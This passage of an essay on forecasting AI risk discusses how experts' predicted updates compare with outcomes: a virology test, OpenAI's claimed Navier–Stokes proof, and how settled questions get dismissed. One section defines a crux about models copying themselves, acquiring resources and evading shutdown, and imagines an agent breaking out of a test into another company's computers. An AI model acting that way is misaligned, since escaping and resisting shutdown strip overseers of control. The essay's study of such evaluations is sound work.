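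Most participants thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, which helped develop the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

Yet o3 was one of the models available to the novices in the trial, so a model that outscored most specialists on the test didn't help novices enough for the trial to detect a difference in how many finished. The test score was a good thing to ask about because the answer would be clear and experts said it would change their estimates a lot, but it may be a poor measure of how much a model helps someone with no training, who can't recognise a wrong answer.

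Early results also don't show whom to trust about the distant future. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions from its 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, though they had disagreed greatly about extinction by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much more to trust a group's forecast for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 are clearly more accurate.

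### The mathematics question

The 2023 collaboration also asked whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. The median sceptic gave a yes a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 10%.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased internal system had solved that problem. The problem asks whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit, when the flow starts out smooth. OpenAI's proof concludes that they can. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language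 that lets a computer check each logical step.

The status of the claim at the announcement was mixed:

- **Claimed:** OpenAI's system found the proof.
- **Open to checking:** OpenAI published both the written proof and the Lean version. A computer can check the logic, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the same as the prize problem.
- **Unresolved:** IBTimes Australia reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay institute had not accepted it.

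Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), presented the problem as solved, while The Straits Times' headline, *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), attributed the claim to OpenAI.

Under the forecasting question's own rule, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy has to decide whether people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI system. The rule doesn't mention the Clay institute. If the proof is correct, what OpenAI describes seems to meet that condition. There was also a dispute over credit, because OpenAI started work after hearing rumours about two other researchers. OpenAI says the two researchers' result concerned a different set of equations, and it recognises their priority on that result.

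A "yes" should change very little, judging by what the participants said in 2023. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would be 0.12% after a "yes" and 0.10% after a "no". The concerned group's medians were 20% and 23.75%, so a "yes" would, if anything, leave them slightly less worried. It would also be odd to count the proof in the concerned group's favour, since the sceptics had thought it twice as likely.

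But there is a good reason to update more than the participants said they would. The question was whether an AI would do this by 2030, so a solution in 2026 and one in the last week of 2029 would both count. A solution three years after the forecast suggests faster progress than one that barely meets the deadline. The organisers could have captured this difference by also asking about an earlier date.

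### The replication question

The collaboration's best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such a finding could come at any time before the end of 2030, so the answer can't be a final "no" until then.

The detailed rule requires evaluators to establish all three abilities, either in real conditions or in tests that closely imitate them. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and into another company's computers has shown that it can hack, and perhaps that it can acquire resources, but not that it could copy itself and then survive a determined attempt to shut it down. An analyst should record such an incident as evidence about the crux and leave the question open until an evaluator reaches a conclusion on all three abilities.

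Some participants explained in advance why a "yes" might not move them much. One sceptic pointed out that a model might barely have the abilities, a "yes" didn't require it to harm anyone, and people would probably respond to a "yes" by improving their safeguards. One concerned participant thought catching these abilities by 2030 would be a good sign, because it would show that the evaluations worked. Anyone can now hold them to these interpretations, which would be much less convincing if first offered after a "yes".

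The two sides could also bet on how much the answers will surprise the sceptics. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the sceptics' value of information (VOI) using the concerned group's higher probabilities of a "yes", the median VOI rose more than a hundredfold.

### Whether people updated as they had said they would

A crux is useful only if people change their minds when they learn the answer. There is little direct evidence on whether they do, and the indirect evidence is not encouraging.

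In 2023 the concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates. Yet the three who lowered their estimates because of the response to GPT-4 did so within the eight weeks of the project, and one went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. This isn't a strict contradiction, since a change in public attention isn't a particular law, but these participants had evidently misjudged how much such news would change their estimates.

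Their stated updates could also change with a little more thought. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question about two AI disasters of increasing size, their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 37% after a "yes" and 23% after a "no". When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, their median after a "yes" was 17%. A "yes" now lowered their estimate instead of raising it, presumably because some of them had come to expect disasters to make governments act. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. The hospital should therefore ask the manager and the tester for their if-then estimates twice, a week apart, before it relies on them.

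The virology test offers a rough check on a larger group. Experts had said their estimate for 2028 would be 1.5% if an AI matched the top team, and o3 did so by April 2025. Later that year, Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters about a slightly broader kind of outbreak. The median was 0.3%, the same as the experts' original estimate without that condition. The forecasters weren't necessarily the same people, and some may not have heard about o3. Others may have expected better safeguards, which the experts in the earlier study thought could remove most of the added risk. Still, the later figure doesn't show the fivefold increase the experts had predicted.

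The biology trial came closest to a proper test. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters beforehand how different results would affect their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak, and 65 of them answered again after learning the real result. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 forecasters lowering their estimates, 30 leaving them unchanged and nine raising them. Parry and colleagues don't compare how each forecaster expected to respond with how that forecaster actually did.

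Six of the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial most accurately lowered their estimates, as did 20 of the other 50, so the rate was 40% in both groups. If surprise had driven the changes, the most accurate forecasters should have changed least. The groups are small, though, and the forecasters had by then seen one another's predictions, which may have influenced them as much as the trial did. An unchanged estimate isn't necessarily a failure, since a forecaster who had always thought the trial irrelevant to outbreaks was right not to change it. To distinguish that forecaster from one who ignored the result, researchers would need to publish each forecaster's promise beside the later estimate.

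### How a settled crux can change nothing

Suppose the technician deletes the test copy with an ordinary account. The manager could still avoid changing position in several ways. The manager could dispute the wording by saying the account wasn't really "ordinary" because the technician had used it for maintenance. The manager could move the threshold by saying an intruder would have to delete every copy. Or the manager could add an auxiliary assumption, a further claim that protects the conclusion from the result, such as that the staff would notice an intruder in time.

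Any of these might be true. People often notice what is wrong with a question only when they see an answer, and it would be foolish to buy a $1 million site because a question was badly worded. The directors need a way to tell a correction to the question from an excuse to reject the answer.

The easiest thing to check is when the change happened. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one of the trial's core tasks to a fifth of its original level after the participants had finished. They did this because of limits in the experiment's design. Although the change came late, they couldn't have known which group it would help, because nobody analysing the results knew yet who had used a language model. It would have been equally fair for the manager to question the technician's account on the morning of the test.

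When the answer is already known, the directors can ask whether the manager would have made the same objection to the opposite result. If the technician had failed to delete the copy, would the manager have called the test invalid because of the account's maintenance history? If not, the history is an excuse. The same question applies to anyone who dismisses OpenAI's proof because it took 10,000 agents. The 2023 question set no limit on effort, so their objection doesn't change its answer. They may have good reason to care what AI can do with little effort, but that is a separate question, which they should write down with its own date.

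Wording can also mislead people who are trying to be fair. The experts interviewed for *Conditional Trees* thought a warning shot in which AI systems took away people's rights or assets would raise the risk of extinction. The concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration, many of whom held similar views, thought a warning shot with many deaths would lower it. Replying to a reader surprised by the first result, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that people might expect a weaker public reaction when nobody dies. They also noted that only four to six experts had answered each of these questions. Someone who had promised to update on "a warning shot" could raise or lower their estimate in good faith, depending on which kind occurred.

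An auxiliary assumption should have its own number and its own test. If the 0.9 for reaching the backups doesn't already allow for alert staff, and the staff would stop a share s of the intruders who could otherwise reach the backups, the chance of a long halt is 10.8% × (1 − s). The staff would have to stop 94% of these intruders to bring the chance down to the manager's original 0.6%, but only about 7.4%, or one in 13, to keep it from exceeding 10%. The manager may therefore be right not to buy the site and still have to give up the claim that the risk is tiny. A few unannounced drills would show whether the staff notice anything.
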